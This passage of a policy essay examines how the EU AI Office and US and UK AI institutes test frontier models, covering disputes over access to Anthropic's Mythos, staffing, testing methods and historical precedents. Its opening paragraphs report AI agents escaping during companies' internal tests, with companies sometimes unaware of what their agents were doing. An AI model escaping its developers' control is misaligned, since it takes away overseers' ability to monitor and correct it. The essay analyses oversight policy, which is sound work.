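ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the companies had reported incidents as the law required. But she admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which means that a legal duty to report could not have given the Commission all the information it needed.

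The agents escaped during internal tests, so the incidents might not be covered by the Act, which has exemptions for research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

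The office's technical ability is harder to judge than its powers. In May Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said the EU had not invested in the computing capacity to analyse a model like Mythos. In June the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued that the office must be able to run its own tests of models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, without relying on developers' statements. In September the Commission was still building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

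Outside experts fill part of the gap. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission uses the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel can advise on what to test, but the office also needs permanent staff who can run the tests and argue with a company's engineers about the results. The Atomic Energy Commission's part-time advisers were often right about reactor safety but could not do the work of its regulatory staff.

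### Who decides what an institute may test

Bletchley Park did not need Germany's permission to intercept its messages, and the researchers who tested emergency cooling in Idaho had their own model reactor core. AI institutes usually have to ask. The dispute over Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, shows how much the answer can vary:

| Date in 2026 | Who wanted access | What happened |
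|---|---|---|
| April | UK institute | Tested the preview |
| May | European Commission | OpenAI offered its own new model; Anthropic refused to share Mythos |
| Late May | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Anthropic proposed access, and months of talks followed |
| By mid-June | Foreign institutions in general | The White House restricted access, and later eased the limits |
| September | ENISA | Began testing Mythos 5, but could not have the newer Mythos 5.1 |
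| September | UK institute | Reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic refused to give the Commission access to Mythos after four meetings, according to El Heraldo's *La UE presiona a Anthropic para acceder a Mythos*. Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA got Mythos 5 about a month after the powers began, but Anthropic had first offered it in May, so the new powers may not have been the reason.

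Anthropic and the US government were both obstacles. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) confirms that White House restrictions complicated the talks. European law can put pressure on an American company, but it cannot make the US government allow an export.

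Partial access limits what an institute can conclude. An institute that tests only Mythos 5 may find a weakness that Anthropic has since fixed, and it will miss any dangerous ability that first appeared in Mythos 5.1. It can compare companies fairly only if each provides its latest model on similar terms.

The institutes also get many of their staff from AI companies. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of AI safety, previously worked at OpenAI, and Burns came from Anthropic. Transformer reports that Burns lost his post partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Ruling out people from one leading company shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

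Testing methods are another weak point. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so testers need a record of every step. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own systems, the company holds that record, and a government that wants to investigate must first ask for it.

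### The national laboratories as an inherited base

The United States has a scientific base much larger than its AI institute. The Energy Department's national laboratories include Los Alamos and others that the Atomic Energy Commission once ran. On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings the laboratories together with 15 federal agencies, universities and companies to use AI in scientific research, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website.

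Genesis has more of the earlier bodies' advantages than the institute does. It starts with existing laboratories and can show scientific results as its product. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, says AI developers have promised Genesis computing worth $2.4 billion, a figure that needs better confirmation. The column argues that Trump should give Genesis a single goal, curing cancer before his term ends. That goal would be as clear as the Moon landing but scientifically much less defined, since cancer is many diseases.

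The laboratories could also help evaluate models. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which of its answers are correct and dangerous. Much of that knowledge is secret, and the laboratories employ people who have it. NIST's May agreements allow classified testing with evaluators from across government, so weapons scientists could take part without leaving their laboratories.

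Some members of Congress have discussed moving the institute out of the Commerce Department, perhaps to the Energy Department. They argue that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. But the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and Genesis depends on their cooperation. An institute there could face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated reactors. Obernolte's bill would only require a study of moving the institute out of NIST.

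### Regulator or emergency programme?

AP compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. If that is the right comparison, weapons programmes and vaccine purchases are poor models for an AI institute. The Vaccine Taskforce and its suppliers both wanted the vaccines to work, whereas a company may lose money if an institute finds its model dangerous. Secrecy and close ties to industry helped some of the earlier bodies but would make an inspector less credible.

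Two people AP interviewed raised concerns that support this objection, although neither was discussing the historical cases. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that officials should publicly explain decisions about AI safety. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, notes that the government is encouraging companies to set up internal evaluations or hire outside evaluators, and asks, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?"

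An AI institute could supervise auditors. A draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have the American institute license private organisations to audit AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Speed would matter much less for this role than clear standards and a reliable way to withdraw licences.

British ministers take the opposite view of the precedents and have twice cited the Vaccine Taskforce when setting up AI units. Their case is strongest on recruitment, because a body that inspects AI needs scarce experts as much as one that buys vaccines, and ordinary civil service hiring is slow for both. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the prospect of AI automating its own research "an urgent question of national readiness",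 though he does not defend the analogy directly. If he is right, a regulator that takes years to build its staff would be ready too late.

Mingyan Liu's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) combines the two approaches. The June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for powerful models and decide which models meet it. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

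This resembles OSRD's use of universities, except that the experts would check a product instead of inventing one. It answers the objection better than a direct comparison with vaccines does, because it borrows a way to get staff quickly without assuming that the government and the companies want the same thing. It would not solve the problem of access. Car inspectors can buy any model from a dealer, but the research centres could test an unreleased AI system only if its developer handed it over, which the executive order leaves voluntary.
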